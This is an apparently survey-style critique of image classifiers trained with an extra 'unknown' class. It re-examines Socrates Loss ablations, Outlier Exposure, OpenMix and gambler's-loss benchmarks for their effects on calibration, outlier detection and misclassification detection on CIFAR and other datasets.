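The main results for the ViT trained from scratch also used α = 1, which is not among the values reported as tested. The Socrates result in that row of the first table is therefore focal loss with γ = 4 and an idle output. Its ECE was 4.10%, compared with 8.87% for the focal baseline, but that baseline used γ = 2, and the search over γ for focal loss stopped at 3. So this comparison shows the benefit of a larger γ and gives no evidence that the unknown class helps.

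Smaller values of α, which give the unknown term more weight, hurt the VGG-16 badly on CIFAR-100. Accuracy fell from 71.74% at α = 0.999 to 71.29% at 0.99, 58.14% at 0.9 and 34.76% at 0.8. ECE rose to 4.51%, 10.01% and 14.63% at those three smaller values. The unknown term may not be the only cause, because images with a low target also count for less in training, so the network may never learn them. On CIFAR-10, α = 0.8 worked well, perhaps because a network can learn ten classes before the targets have fallen far.

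Another set of runs changed the strength of the unknown term directly. In the full loss, β is usually small, and the focal factor shrinks the unknown term further. The table lists five versions, roughly in order of how strongly they reward putting probability on "unknown". All five keep the focal factor on the true-class term.

| Unknown term | ECE, VGG-16 | ECE, ResNet-110 |
|---|---|---|
| Off (α = 1) | 3.37 | not tested |
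| Full Socrates Loss | 3.31 | 2.64 |
| Without the focal factor | 3.90 | 3.01 |
| β fixed at 1 | 4.52 | 5.14 |
| β fixed at 1, without the focal factor | 8.93 | 6.39 |

Fixing β at 1 makes the unknown term stronger, though Gómez-Gálvez and colleagues describe it as removing the dynamic penalty. They take the resulting higher ECE as evidence that the penalty is essential. The results show that using β to restrain the unknown term is useful. But the VGG-16 did about as well without the unknown term, so the results do not show that the term itself improves calibration.

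The paper also compares two definitions of β. The first subtracts u from the largest output other than the true class's, counting "unknown". The second does the same but leaves "unknown" out of the maximum. If β cannot be negative, as the paper specifies, both definitions give the same value for every image. The reported results still differ by 0.14 points of ECE and 0.36 points of accuracy at epoch 300. Either the code allows negative values in the second version, or the difference is noise and indicates roughly how much results can vary between identical methods.

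### Ablation rows that match the tuned baselines

One result seems to contradict the α = 1 run. Gómez-Gálvez and colleagues include a version without the adaptive target, which they call equivalent to focal loss. Its ECE with the VGG-16 was 7.43%, more than double that of the full loss. Setting α = 1 also fixes the target at 1, but that run had an ECE of 3.37%. The two loss formulas are identical if γ is the same.

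A difference in γ probably explains this. The ablation study is supposed to keep the settings chosen for Socrates Loss, including γ = 2 for the VGG-16. But the results in the row called equivalent to focal loss almost exactly match those of the separately tuned focal baseline, which used γ = 1. The row called equivalent to self-adaptive training likewise matches the tuned baseline for that method.

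| Network and method | Ablation row, accuracy / ECE | Tuned baseline, accuracy / ECE |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, focal loss | 72.08 / 7.43 | 72.07 / 7.44 |
| VGG-16, self-adaptive training | 66.53 / 11.87 | 66.52 / 11.87 |
| ResNet-110, focal loss | 77.77 / 7.62 | 77.76 / 7.62 |
| ResNet-110, self-adaptive training | 76.18 / 8.06 | 76.17 / 8.07 |

All eight pairs of numbers agree to within 0.01. Different settings would be very unlikely to produce such close agreement, since the accuracy of the VGG-16 focal baseline had a standard deviation of 0.47 points even between runs. The paper does not say that it reused the baselines, so the reuse is an inference from the published numbers.

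The course of training supports it. With the VGG-16, the accuracy of the row called equivalent to self-adaptive training dropped from 71.80% at epoch 200 to 66.06% at epoch 250. The tuned baseline switched to moving targets at epoch 200, whereas Socrates Loss moves its targets from the start. For focal loss, the ECE of the ablation row can be compared with two versions of Socrates Loss:

| Epoch | Row called equivalent to focal loss | Socrates Loss, γ = 1, α = 0.999 | Socrates Loss, γ = 2, α = 1 |
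|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2.13 | 3.17 | 4.78 |
| 100 | 1.96 | 1.78 | 4.49 |
| 150 | 4.58 | 4.15 | 3.63 |
| 200 | 6.64 | 6.20 | 3.88 |
| 300 | 7.43 | 6.86 | 3.37 |

From epoch 100 onward, the ablation row stayed close to the γ = 1 column. With γ = 2, it should have followed the last column. So most of the adaptive target's apparent benefit, and most of Socrates Loss's advantage over focal loss in this setting, probably comes from comparing γ = 2 with γ = 1.

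It is unclear why the focal baseline used γ = 1. Gómez-Gálvez and colleagues say they considered 1, 2 and 3, and they recommend choosing the model closest to zero error and zero ECE. By that rule, the α = 1 run with γ = 2 beats the focal baseline. Unless the idle output matters far more than the formula suggests, they favoured accuracy when choosing the focal loss model and calibration when choosing the Socrates Loss model.

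### What is left for the unknown class

Comparing runs with the same γ, with and without the unknown term, gives a fairer estimate of the term's effect. The published results allow four such comparisons on CIFAR-100, with cross-entropy as the γ = 0 run without the term.

| Network | γ | ECE without unknown term | ECE with unknown term | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 0 | 13.01 | 11.85 | 1.16 |
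| VGG-16 | 1 | 7.44 | 6.86 | 0.58 |
| VGG-16 | 2 | 3.37 | 3.31 | 0.06 |
| ResNet-110 | 0 | 9.51 | 9.27 | 0.24 |

The adaptive target and unknown term together lowered ECE slightly in each comparison. With the VGG-16, the benefit shrank as γ increased and was negligible at the γ that gave the best calibration. The full Socrates Loss lowered ECE by 9.70 points relative to cross-entropy, and the version without the unknown term lowered it by 9.64.

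The ResNet-110 results leave more room for the unknown class to have helped. Socrates Loss had an ECE of 2.64% with γ = 1, while focal loss had 7.62% with γ = 3. Gómez-Gálvez and colleagues found that the focal network was underconfident, which suggests that its γ was too high. If they also tried focal loss with γ = 1 and found it no better, the unknown class could be helping. But they don't report results for other values of γ, and the VGG-16 comparison makes it risky to assume that their tuning found the best one for focal loss.

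The unknown term was most likely to affect the results on CIFAR-10, where the targets moved quickly. But Socrates Loss used γ = 2 there and the focal baseline used γ = 1, so the difference in ECE again reflects both the unknown term and the change in γ. All the ablations used CIFAR-100, so they don't separate the two effects on CIFAR-10.

### Runs that would isolate the unknown class

The most useful missing run is ordinary focal loss, with K outputs and the same γ as Socrates Loss. Every setting needs this run, and the search for γ should use the same values and selection rule for both losses. For the ViT trained from scratch, that means testing focal loss with γ = 4.

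A second run would keep the extra output but set α = 1. If its results matched those of ordinary focal loss, that would show that the idle output has no effect of its own. This run would be most useful for the ResNet-110 and for CIFAR-10, where the published results don't show how much the unknown class contributes.

A third run would let the targets move as usual but set β to zero. The loss would still give less weight to images that had long been difficult for the network, but it would no longer reward probability on "unknown". The α = 1 run removes both the unknown term and the changing weights, but comparing the β = 0 run with the full loss would separate their effects.

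Five seeds may not be enough for these comparisons. Given the standard deviations reported for the VGG-16, a difference in ECE would have to be about half a point to be clearly distinguishable from noise. Detecting a difference of 0.2 points would take roughly 30 runs of each version. The results should also include the share of images whose top output is "unknown", and accuracy and ECE with the prediction restricted to the real classes, so that readers can tell a change in scoring from a change in calibration.

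## What changes when the unknown class gets its own training samples?

Socrates Loss and the methods it builds on can raise the unknown output u only on labelled images, where it competes with the true class. If the unknown class has its own training samples, ordinary cross-entropy raises u on those samples and lowers it on real images. u then measures how closely an input resembles the unknown-class samples.

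Training samples for the unknown class can help with one task and make another worse. A hospital might want accurate confidence on the diseases in the training data, which is calibration. It might want a warning when the network has probably labeled one of those diseases as another, which is *misclassification detection*, or when a scan shows a disease that wasn't in the training data, which is outlier detection.

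### Samples from the network's own feature space

The artificial-sample method of Wang and colleagues, Energy-Based Open-World Softmax, uses this loss:

loss = average of (−log p) over real images + λ · average of (−log u) over artificial samples

Here p is the probability of the true class, and λ sets how much the samples count.

Each sample is a point in feature space, meaning a list of numbers like the one an intermediate layer produces from an image. To draw a sample, the program starts at a random point and repeatedly takes a small step in the direction that lowers u, adding some random noise each time. The steps tend to move the point towards places where the network gives little probability to "unknown", while the noise keeps the samples from all ending up in the same spot. The network then trains on the final point with the label "unknown".

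Where feature space contains no real images, only the unknown-class samples affect the network, so u rises and later samples drift elsewhere. Low u also attracts samples to regions where real images are common, but cross-entropy on the real images pushes u back down. The balance depends on how many real images are there. Wang and colleagues argue that the sum of the K class outputs therefore becomes proportional to the density of the data.

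A simplified calculation, separate from the paper's proof, shows roughly why. Let d be the density of real data at some point and s the density of samples. The loss is lowest there when

1 − u = d / (d + λ · s)

Suppose the sampler visits points in proportion to 1/u, so that s = c/u for some constant c. Then

1 − u = u² · d / (λ · c)

The left-hand side is the sum of the K class outputs. Where real data is sparse, u is close to 1 and the sum is nearly proportional to d. As d grows, the sum levels off because it can't exceed 1. The sum is about 0.01 when d/(λ · c) is 0.01, 0.38 when the ratio is 1, and 0.90 when the ratio is 100.

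A dense part of feature space can contain both cats and dogs, so high density does not make the class certain. At this optimum, the renormalised outputs equal the true class probabilities, and the raw outputs equal those probabilities multiplied by 1 − u. The raw confidence is therefore too low on a test set of ordinary images. If the network can classify a group of images with 95% accuracy and the class outputs sum to 0.90, its raw confidence is 0.86. Making λ ten times larger, with c unchanged, lowers the sum to 0.73 and the confidence to 0.69.

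So λ can limit the model's confidence. Some of the improvement in ECE may have the same cause as with focal loss, where underconfidence built into the loss offsets overconfidence from overfitting.

On CIFAR-100, expected calibration error (ECE) fell from 19.1% with an ordinary softmax to 1.08%. On Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes, it fell from 25.2% to 3.45%. Accuracy stayed roughly the same on both.

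The comparison with temperature scaling is less convincing. Fitting a temperature requires held-out images, so Wang and colleagues applied temperature scaling to a network trained on less data than their method used. Guo and colleagues had already achieved a similar drop on CIFAR-100 with temperature scaling, so the result doesn't by itself show that the unknown class is necessary.

Drawing the samples takes time because every move requires a gradient through the network. A training step took 25.15 seconds when the sampler worked on pixels. It took 2.37 seconds when the sampler worked on the features of a late layer, because each gradient had to pass through only the last part of the network. However, samples drawn from those features can train only the layers that come after them, so the earlier layers still learn from real images alone.

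A later paper, *Dual Energy-Based Model with Open-World Uncertainty Estimation for Out-of-distribution Detection* (2025), also builds on energy-based modelling, but to detect outliers.

### A uniform answer or an extra class?

Real photographs are a simpler source of samples. In *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018) trained classifiers on photographs from outside the known classes. Their method, Outlier Exposure, keeps only the K outputs for the known classes and adds a second cross-entropy term to the loss, which trains the network to give each class a probability of 1/K on an outlier. If the highest probability for an input is low, the input is likely an outlier.

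Hendrycks and colleagues fine-tuned ordinary networks for ten epochs, using uniform targets for outlier images, then tested them on kinds of outlier not in the training data. With the threshold set to catch 95% of outliers, the share of CIFAR-10 test images wrongly flagged as outliers fell from 34.9% to 9.5%, and on CIFAR-100 it fell from 62.7% to 38.5%. Training on outlier images also improved classifiers with a reject class, but these remained less competitive than classifiers with uniform targets.

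Thulasidasan and colleagues came to the opposite conclusion in their 2021 work on outliers. They labelled the outliers as class K+1 and compared this method's false alarm rate with that of Outlier Exposure on the same kind of network. With CIFAR-10 as the known classes, the rate against photographs of scenes was 0.22% for the extra class and 17.3% for Outlier Exposure. With CIFAR-100, the rates were 23.4% and 49.8%. Against house numbers, the CIFAR-100 rates were much closer, at 40.5% and 42.9%, and the extra class's rate had a standard deviation of 12 points across runs.

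The figures for Outlier Exposure came from its original paper, which used fine-tuned networks. Hendrycks and colleagues found that training from scratch with outliers worked better, lowering the average CIFAR-10 false alarm rate from 9.50% to 6.15%. Differences in training may therefore explain part of the gap.

Bitterwolf, Meinke and colleagues (2022), in *Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection*, removed this problem by training both kinds of network in the same way. They also worked out what each loss teaches a network at the population optimum. Let π be the probability that an input comes from the known classes and not from the training outliers, and let q_k be the probability of class k if it does. The outputs are then

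extra class: p_k = π · q_k and u = 1 − π

uniform target: p_k = π · q_k + (1 − π) / K

Suppose half of all inputs that look like the earlier blurred photo are outliers, and the other half are cats, dogs and foxes in the proportions 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. With an extra class, the outputs are 0.30, 0.15 and 0.05 for the animals and 0.50 for "unknown". Dividing the animal outputs by 1 − u recovers 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. With a uniform target, the outputs are 0.47, 0.32 and 0.22, the same as for a photo that certainly shows one of the three animals and has those true probabilities. The extra class therefore separates doubt about which animal the photo shows from doubt about whether it shows any of the three, which the uniform target mixes together.

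If the training outliers look nothing like the known classes, π is close to 1 on every known image, and both losses lead to the true class probabilities. Any gain in calibration on known classes would then have to come from how training proceeds, as with the losses that need no outliers.

The formulas also show that a network with an extra class can score an input in more than one way, such as by 1 − u or by the largest class output. The largest class output falls both when the input looks like an outlier and when its class is ambiguous. The table shows Bitterwolf and colleagues' results for classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, with a separate photo collection as the training outliers. Each figure is the percentage of outliers wrongly accepted when the threshold accepts 95% of known images. The average covers seven kinds of outlier.

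| Training and score | CIFAR-100 images | House numbers | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| No outliers, top probability | 60.4 | 47.9 | 53.0 |
| Uniform target, top probability | 54.1 | 9.6 | 15.2 |
| Extra class, 1 − u | 72.0 | 2.4 | 18.8 |
| Extra class, largest class output | 55.2 | 7.5 | 16.5 |

The choice of score affected the results more than the choice of training target. Ranking by 1 − u worked best on house numbers, which look very different from CIFAR-10 images. On CIFAR-100 images, which look similar, it did worse than an ordinary classifier trained without outliers. Ranking by the same network's largest class output instead brought the result close to that of the uniform target.

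Outliers similar to the known classes remained hard to detect with every method. When the known classes came from CIFAR-100 and the outliers from CIFAR-10, about 84.5% of outliers went undetected with either the uniform target or the better score for the extra class, compared with 80.6% for an ordinary classifier.

Across five combinations of datasets, the ordinary classifier averaged 60.8%, the uniform target 19.5%, and the extra class between 19.3% and 19.6%, depending on the score. Training on outliers therefore made a large difference, but the choice of target barely mattered. The earlier disagreement between Hendrycks and colleagues and Thulasidasan and colleagues probably comes more from how they trained and scored their networks than from the extra class.

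An ordinary K-output network can also store this information. Adding the same constant to all its logits doesn't change the softmax probabilities, so the overall level of the logits can carry another signal. The usual measure of this level is log(exp(z_1) + … + exp(z_K)), whose negative is called the *energy*. One detection method trains the energy to be low on known images and high on outliers. Bitterwolf and colleagues proved that at the optimum this gives the same ranking as π, while the class probabilities remain exactly q_k.

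In practice, fine-tuning with this method lowered accuracy from 95.2% to 94.1% on CIFAR-10 and from 77.2% to 73.5% on CIFAR-100. *Uncertainty Calibration with Energy Based Instance-wise Scaling in the Wild Dataset* (2024) avoids retraining by using energy to correct confidence separately for each image after training. It aims to do this for both known images and outliers.

### Which outliers to train on

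A network can learn to recognise its training outliers by a cue that doesn't help it detect other outliers. Hendrycks and colleagues used ordinary images distorted with noise as training outliers. The classifier quickly memorised the noise pattern and got no better at detecting new kinds of outlier.

They also tested a generative network that produced images near the boundaries between classes. The false alarm rate on CIFAR-10 was 32.3% for the ordinary classifier and 37.3% with the generated images. Fine-tuning that network on real outliers lowered the rate to 11.8%. These experiments measured outlier detection, so they don't contradict the low ECE that Wang and colleagues obtained with artificial samples.

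The variety of outlier images used in training seems to matter more than their number. Hendrycks and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 classifier on outliers from different numbers of CIFAR-100 classes. Its detection score, the area under the precision-recall curve, was 78.5% with 10 outlier classes, 85.1% with 30 and 85.3% with 50. Using the ten CIFAR-10 classes as outliers hardly helped a CIFAR-100 classifier. Cutting the large web collection to 50,000 images had a negligible effect.

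The training outliers don't have to resemble those the network will receive later. A classifier for house numbers learned to detect emojis and photographed letters after training with natural images as outliers. But if the training outliers are too easy to tell from the known classes, the network may learn a superficial cue. Hendrycks and colleagues saw this with text, where processing the outliers to look more like the known data improved detection significantly.

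A single extra class might respond only to outliers that lie in a particular direction in feature space, because its logit is a weighted sum of features. Thulasidasan and colleagues raise this objection but report that the extra class detected many kinds of outlier well in their tests. *Does Your Dermatology Classifier Know What It Doesn't Know?* (2021) instead uses several abstention classes for outliers. Rare skin conditions vary widely, and the paper conjectures that fitting them all into one class overburdens the network.

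### Confidence when half the inputs are outliers

Hendrycks and colleagues also reported that Outlier Exposure improves calibration, but they measured it on test sets in which half the images were outliers. They counted every prediction on an outlier as wrong, since the correct answer was not among the K classes. Before comparing the two networks, they applied temperature scaling to both, using held-out images from the known classes.

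In these tests, the average gap between confidence and accuracy fell from 12.6% to 5.6% on CIFAR-10, from 11.3% to 6.5% on CIFAR-100 and from 10.9% to 2.4% on SVHN. This gap is the ECE, calculated with about 100 predictions in each bin.

A network can make such gains without any change to its confidence on known images. Suppose it is 95% confident and 95% accurate on known images, and has an average confidence of 60% on outliers, where every prediction counts as wrong. On a test set with equal numbers of each, its average confidence is 77.5% and its accuracy is 47.5%. Lowering its confidence on outliers to 10% reduces the gap between confidence and accuracy from 30 points to 5, while its ECE on known images stays at zero.

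With K outputs, confidence can never fall below 1/K, even on random noise. Hendrycks and colleagues removed this floor by rescaling confidence with

(confidence − 1/K) / (1 − 1/K)

Rescaling the confidences reduced the average gap on the mixed CIFAR-10 set further, from 5.6% to 4.1%. But it would harm a network that was already calibrated on known images, because it would lower a correct confidence of 0.6 to 0.56 with ten classes and to 0.2 with two. Adding an unknown class makes rescaling unnecessary, because the network's confidence in every known class can then fall to zero.

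A different problem with the extra class is that u depends on the share of outliers in the training mix. Suppose half the training inputs are outliers and the network correctly gives an image a u of 0.5. If only 1% of inputs are outliers when the network is in use, the correct u for the same image is 0.01. On a standard test set, which contains no outliers, it is zero.

Giving the unknown class its own training samples affects which confidence one should use. At the optimum, the raw class outputs are calibrated for inputs with the same share of outliers as the training data, while the renormalised outputs are calibrated for inputs with no outliers. Adjusting the raw outputs to a different share requires multiplying the odds of "unknown", u / (1 − u), by the new odds of meeting an outlier and dividing by the old ones. This correction assumes that the outliers are of the same kind as in training,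 which is rarely true.

### Mistakes do not look like outliers

Training on outliers lowers confidence on strange images, but Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2023) found in *OpenMix* that one such method, Outlier Exposure, makes wrong predictions harder to detect from confidence. The table gives their results for three networks on CIFAR-10. For wrong predictions, each figure is the percentage accepted when the threshold accepts 95% of right ones. For outliers, it is the average percentage accepted across six collections.

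| Network | What slips through | Ordinary training | Outlier Exposure | OpenMix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-110 | Wrong predictions | 43.3 | 46.9 | 39.6 |
| ResNet-110 | Outliers | 51.7 | 5.3 | 39.7 |
| Wide ResNet | Wrong predictions | 30.2 | 38.8 | 22.1 |
| Wide ResNet | Outliers | 40.8 | 3.5 | 16.9 |
| DenseNet | Wrong predictions | 38.6 | 45.9 | 33.6 |
| DenseNet | Outliers | 48.6 | 5.3 | 32.8 |

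Outlier Exposure caught nearly all the outliers but missed more of the network's own mistakes, and the same happened on CIFAR-100. Zhu and colleagues attribute this to two effects. Outlier Exposure lowers the network's confidence in correct predictions, bringing it closer to its confidence in wrong ones. It also packs the features of each class into a tighter cluster. This makes distant outliers easy to separate but erases differences between typical and borderline members of a class, so a cat that the network mistakes for a dog ends up deep inside the dog cluster.

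The outliers are also poor examples of mistakes. A misclassified picture of a cat still shows a cat and lies close to the known classes, whereas a random photograph from the web usually lies far from them. Learning to recognise random photographs therefore teaches the network little about images like the misclassified cat.

OpenMix narrows this distance by blending each outlier with a training image, pixel by pixel, and blending their labels in the same proportions. A picture made of 70% cat and 30% outlier gets the target 0.7 for cat and 0.3 for "unknown". The network trains on these blends alongside the ordinary images. The blends fill the sparse region between the known classes and the outliers, where ordinary training does nothing to lower the network's confidence. At test time, the prediction and its confidence are based only on the K real classes.

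Zhu and colleagues tested the parts of the method separately on a ResNet-110. The next table gives the error rate in percent, averaged over all levels of coverage.

| Training | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.95 | 8.9 |
| Unblended outliers, unknown class | 0.96 | 9.4 |
| Blended outliers, uniform target | 1.24 | 10.0 |
| Blended outliers, unknown class (OpenMix) | 0.63 | 7.4 |

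The last two rows use blended images but different targets for the outlier part. The uniform target would give the example above 0.73 for cat and 0.03 for each of the other nine classes, whereas the unknown class leaves those nine at zero. Switching from the uniform target to the unknown class halved the average error on CIFAR-10. This is better evidence for the extra output than the Socrates Loss ablations, although it concerns misclassification detection rather than ECE. In the second row, an unknown class with unblended outliers did not improve misclassification detection.

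Some of the gain comes from higher accuracy, which lowers the average error even if the ranking of the predictions stays the same. Accuracy rose from 94.3% to 95.0% on CIFAR-10 and from 73.3% to 75.8% on CIFAR-100. Comparing OpenMix with RegMixup, which blends ordinary training images with each other, helps separate the effect of accuracy from that of better ranking. On CIFAR-10 with the Wide ResNet, both methods reached about 97.1% accuracy, but the average error was 0.23% with OpenMix and 0.34% with RegMixup, so OpenMix ranked the predictions better. On CIFAR-100 with the same network, the average errors were 3.96% and 4.04%, a difference smaller than the variation between runs.

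The outliers' content seems to matter less here than their position relative to the training images. Even blending training images with random noise improved results notably, though real photographs worked better. As Zhu and colleagues moved the blends closer to the training images, the benefit first grew and then shrank.

OpenMix also helped on images with 15 kinds of severe corruption, such as blur and noise. For the CIFAR-10 ResNet-110, the chance that a right prediction had higher confidence than a wrong one rose from 73.3% to 80.4%. But OpenMix was much worse than Outlier Exposure at detecting outliers, as the first table shows. Someone who needs to detect both wrong predictions and outliers would have to accept a compromise or use two scores.

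Like error at a given coverage, all these results measure ranking and not calibration.

### When some classes are rare

A uniform target makes less sense when the known classes differ greatly in size. Miao, Pang and colleagues (2023), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection in Long-Tailed Recognition with Calibrated Outlier Class Learning*, studied datasets in which the most common class had 100 times as many training images as the rarest. A network trained on such data favours the common classes, which conflicts with a target that gives all classes equal probability on outliers. With an extra class, there is no need to assume how an outlier's probability should be spread over the known classes.

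The extra class accepted fewer outliers than the uniform target when the threshold was set to accept 95% of known images. On the unbalanced CIFAR-10, the share of outliers accepted fell from 53.2% with the uniform target to 41.1% with the extra class. It fell from 86.3% to 81.9% on the unbalanced CIFAR-100, and from 91.0% to 77.5% on an unbalanced ImageNet. Accuracy was one or two percentage points higher with the extra class on the CIFAR datasets and slightly higher on ImageNet. However, the overall ranking of known images against outliers hardly changed. On CIFAR-10, the chance that a known image ranked above an outlier was 89.8% with the uniform target and 89.9% with the extra class.

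The extra class helped mainly with the rare classes. When Miao and colleagues compared outliers only with images from the rare CIFAR-10 classes, 72.1% of the outliers went undetected with the uniform target and 52.7% with the extra class. For the common classes, the extra class was slightly worse, with 22.7% undetected compared with 20.6% for the uniform target.

The extra class also did worse than the uniform target on some kinds of outlier. The CIFAR-100 network accepted 86.4% of house-number images as known with the extra class, compared with 81.0% with the uniform target. The extra class also made the network worse at ranking CIFAR-10 images below known ones, which Miao and colleagues attribute to the similarity between CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. If the outliers look much like the known classes, the network has difficulty learning an outlier class.

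The network still misclassified outliers as common classes and rare-class images as outliers. Miao and colleagues added two terms to the training loss to reduce these errors. One pulls each rare-class image towards a learned reference point for its class and away from outliers, and the other keeps a margin between outliers and the common classes.

After training, they also subtract τ · log n from each logit, where n is the class's share of the training images and τ is a setting. For the unknown class they set n to 1, so its logit doesn't change. If τ is 1, the logit rises by 0.92 for a class with 40% of the images and by 5.52 for a class with 0.4%. The correction therefore raises every real class relative to "unknown", and it raises rare classes the most.

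On the unbalanced CIFAR-10, this correction alone increased accuracy from 74.5% to 79.4% overall and from 56.5% to 76.6% on the rare classes. It also reduced the share of undetected outliers from 41.1% to 34.4%. The two training terms alone reduced that share to a similar level (33.9%) but barely changed accuracy (75.2%). With everything combined, accuracy reached 81.6% and the share of undetected outliers fell to 30.9%.

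The logit correction that Miao and colleagues call "calibration" is meant to compensate for class sizes, and these results don't compare confidence with accuracy. If all classes are equally common in use, removing the training frequencies is a sensible way to correct the probabilities of the real classes relative to each other. Setting n to 1 for the unknown class reflects a judgement that detecting outliers matters as much as classifying known images, not an estimate of how often outliers occur. The corrected u can therefore rank inputs, but it shouldn't be read as the probability that an input is an outlier.

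## Do the gains hold in tests by other researchers?

In independent tests, the best-supported gain is higher accuracy when many training labels are wrong. The unknown output is usually worse than an ordinary network's confidence at ranking right predictions above wrong ones, although training with an unknown class sometimes improves the class probabilities slightly. The few independent tests of calibration show almost no effect.

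### The gambler's loss on six datasets

*A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection in Image Classification* (Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues, 2022) is the broadest test, and it covers the gambler's loss. It compared twelve ways of detecting a convolutional network's mistakes and reported accuracy, ranking and calibration for each. It used CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, SVHN and three sets of larger pictures: wildlife camera photographs (iWildCam), microscope images of tissue (CAMELYON), and ImageNet photographs sorted into 13 broad classes (BREEDS).

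They scored networks trained with the gambler's loss using either the unknown output or the largest class probability, averaging the latter over 50 passes through the network with random parts switched off (Monte Carlo dropout). The averaging helps ordinary networks too, so the table includes them with and without it. Each figure is the error rate in percent, averaged over all levels of coverage.

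| Dataset | Ordinary, class probability | Gambler's loss, unknown output | Ordinary, class probability with dropout | Gambler's loss, class probability with dropout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| iWildCam | 6.23 | 10.1 | 5.26 | 5.48 |
| BREEDS | 0.82 | 1.10 | 0.78 | 0.71 |
| CAMELYON | 1.01 | 0.41 | 0.69 | 0.43 |
| CIFAR-100 | 7.02 | 8.98 | 6.70 | 6.63 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.52 | 0.53 |
| SVHN | 0.49 | 0.57 | 0.48 | 0.46 |

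The unknown output did worse than ordinary confidence on four of the six datasets. The comparison is clearest on CIFAR-100, where the two networks were almost equally accurate (75.2% and 75.1%). There, a right prediction scored higher than a wrong one 82.1% of the time with the unknown output and 87.4% of the time with ordinary confidence. On iWildCam, the figures were 80.2% and 89.1%.

On CIFAR-10, the accuracy gain held up but the ranking gain did not. The network with the unknown output made 12% fewer errors than the ordinary network, close to the 10% that Liu and colleagues had found. Its ranking was marginally worse, at 93.4% compared with 93.7%. Its average error was slightly lower, but only because it was more accurate. On the other five datasets, accuracy rose on one, fell on two and stayed about the same on two.

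A faulty implementation is an unlikely explanation. Jaeger and colleagues' version of the gambler's loss did better on CIFAR-10 than the original. At 90% coverage, its error was 1.37%, against 2.19% in the original paper, mainly because their network was a better classifier to begin with.

The unknown output was clearly better on CAMELYON, where it improved both accuracy and ranking. But results on this dataset varied so much between runs that Jaeger and colleagues trained ten networks for each method instead of the usual five. On tissue from a hospital that was not in the training data, the unknown output did worse, with an average error of 21.8% compared with 14.3% for ordinary confidence.

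### Using the extra class only during training

If the unknown output ranks images poorly, the extra class can still be used during training and ignored afterwards. Comparing the last two columns of the table tests this approach, since both use class probabilities with dropout and differ only in the training loss and its settings.

The gambler's loss did better on four of the six datasets. The improvement was large on CAMELYON and about 10% on BREEDS, though each BREEDS result is an average of only two runs. On the other four datasets, the results for the two losses were within about 4% of each other. Jaeger and colleagues concluded that the gambler's loss seems to improve the class probabilities for familiar kinds of images.

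On CIFAR-100, switching from the unknown output to the class probabilities cut the average error of the gambler's networks from 8.98% to 6.63%. Dropout probably accounts for only a small part of this drop, because it lowered the ordinary network's error by 0.3 points. The payoff also changed, because Jaeger and colleagues chose it separately for each score. Still, the result fits Liu and colleagues' view that the loss helps through the features the network learns. It also fits the earlier calculation that the unknown output is redundant at best once the class probabilities are known.

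The chosen payoffs suggest that abstention contributes little. For the class probabilities on CIFAR-10, which has 10 classes, Jaeger and colleagues list a payoff of 20. Abstaining is pointless when the payoff exceeds the number of classes, so the network gave its best class probabilities at a setting where it should not use the unknown class. For the unknown output on the same dataset, they chose a payoff of 2.2.

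They also had more chances to find a good network with the gambler's loss, because they used validation images to pick its payoff from at least four values. The ordinary network with dropout had no such setting to adjust. This extra tuning could easily produce differences of one or two percent.

Another benchmark, *Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification* (2024), compares 18 methods, including the gambler's loss and self-adaptive training, by their error at a given coverage. This error reflects accuracy and ranking but not calibration. The table shows the error in percent on one of the benchmark's datasets. The methods in the last two rows add a term to self-adaptive training that penalises spread-out predictions.

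| Training and score | 99% coverage | 95% coverage | 90% coverage | 85% coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, class probability | 13.7 | 11.7 | 10.3 | 9.2 |
| Gambler's loss | 25.5 | 22.8 | 22.0 | 21.7 |
| Self-adaptive, unknown output | 13.3 | 12.4 | 11.8 | 10.1 |
| Self-adaptive, class probability | 13.6 | 12.5 | 12.1 | 10.9 |
| Self-adaptive with entropy term, unknown output | 14.1 | 13.8 | 12.4 | 12.1 |
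| Self-adaptive with entropy term, class probability | 14.2 | 11.6 | 10.8 | 9.5 |

Most of these figures have an uncertainty of about 1.4 points, so self-adaptive training performed about as well as an ordinary network. *Self-Adaptive Training* had reported a much larger gain on its own two datasets, a relative improvement of up to 50% over earlier methods. Ignoring the unknown output and scoring by class probabilities made no clear difference to plain self-adaptive training, but it lowered the error by 1.6 to 2.6 points at coverages of 95% and below when the loss included the entropy term.

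At 90% coverage, the network trained with the gambler's loss had more than twice the error of the ordinary network. Poor ranking can't be the main reason, because the gambler's network already had an error of 25.5% when it answered nearly every image. It had learned less, as one would expect if the payoff or the warm-up didn't suit the data. Results on one dataset can't show how common such failures are, but they are consistent with the earlier evidence that the loss is hard to tune.

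### Calibration

Jaeger and colleagues also measured the ECE of every score, rounding to whole percentages. For class probabilities with dropout, the gambler's loss made almost no difference. On iWildCam, ECE was 11% with the gambler's loss and 10% with ordinary training. On CIFAR-100, it was 2% and 3%, respectively. On the other four datasets, the rounded ECEs were equal.

Training with the gambler's loss didn't improve calibration when the images changed either. On corrupted versions of the CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 test images, such as blurred or noisy copies, ECE was 9% with the gambler's loss and 7% with ordinary training. On tissue images from the new hospital, it was 21% and 14%, respectively.

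The unknown output was a poor measure of confidence. The score based on it had an ECE of 25% on CIFAR-100 and 24% on iWildCam, compared with 6% and 14% for an ordinary network's class probabilities. The score's ECEs are almost the same as the networks' error rates, 24.8% and 24.5%. A score near 100% for every image has an ECE about equal to the error rate, so the unknown output was probably close to zero on nearly all test images, including those the network got wrong.

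This fits the earlier calculation that the gambler's loss drives u to zero once a large network has memorised its training labels. The small remaining differences in u can still be used to rank images, but the size of u is a poor measure of the chance of an error.

Jaeger and colleagues warn that their calibration results don't compare different kinds of score fairly, because they rescaled only some scores to lie between 0 and 1. The comparison of class probabilities from the two losses avoids this problem, since neither needed rescaling. But it covers only networks that used dropout at test time, and averaging over 50 passes already lowers overconfidence. On CIFAR-100, for example, averaging cut the ordinary network's ECE from 6% to 3%, which left less for the loss to improve.

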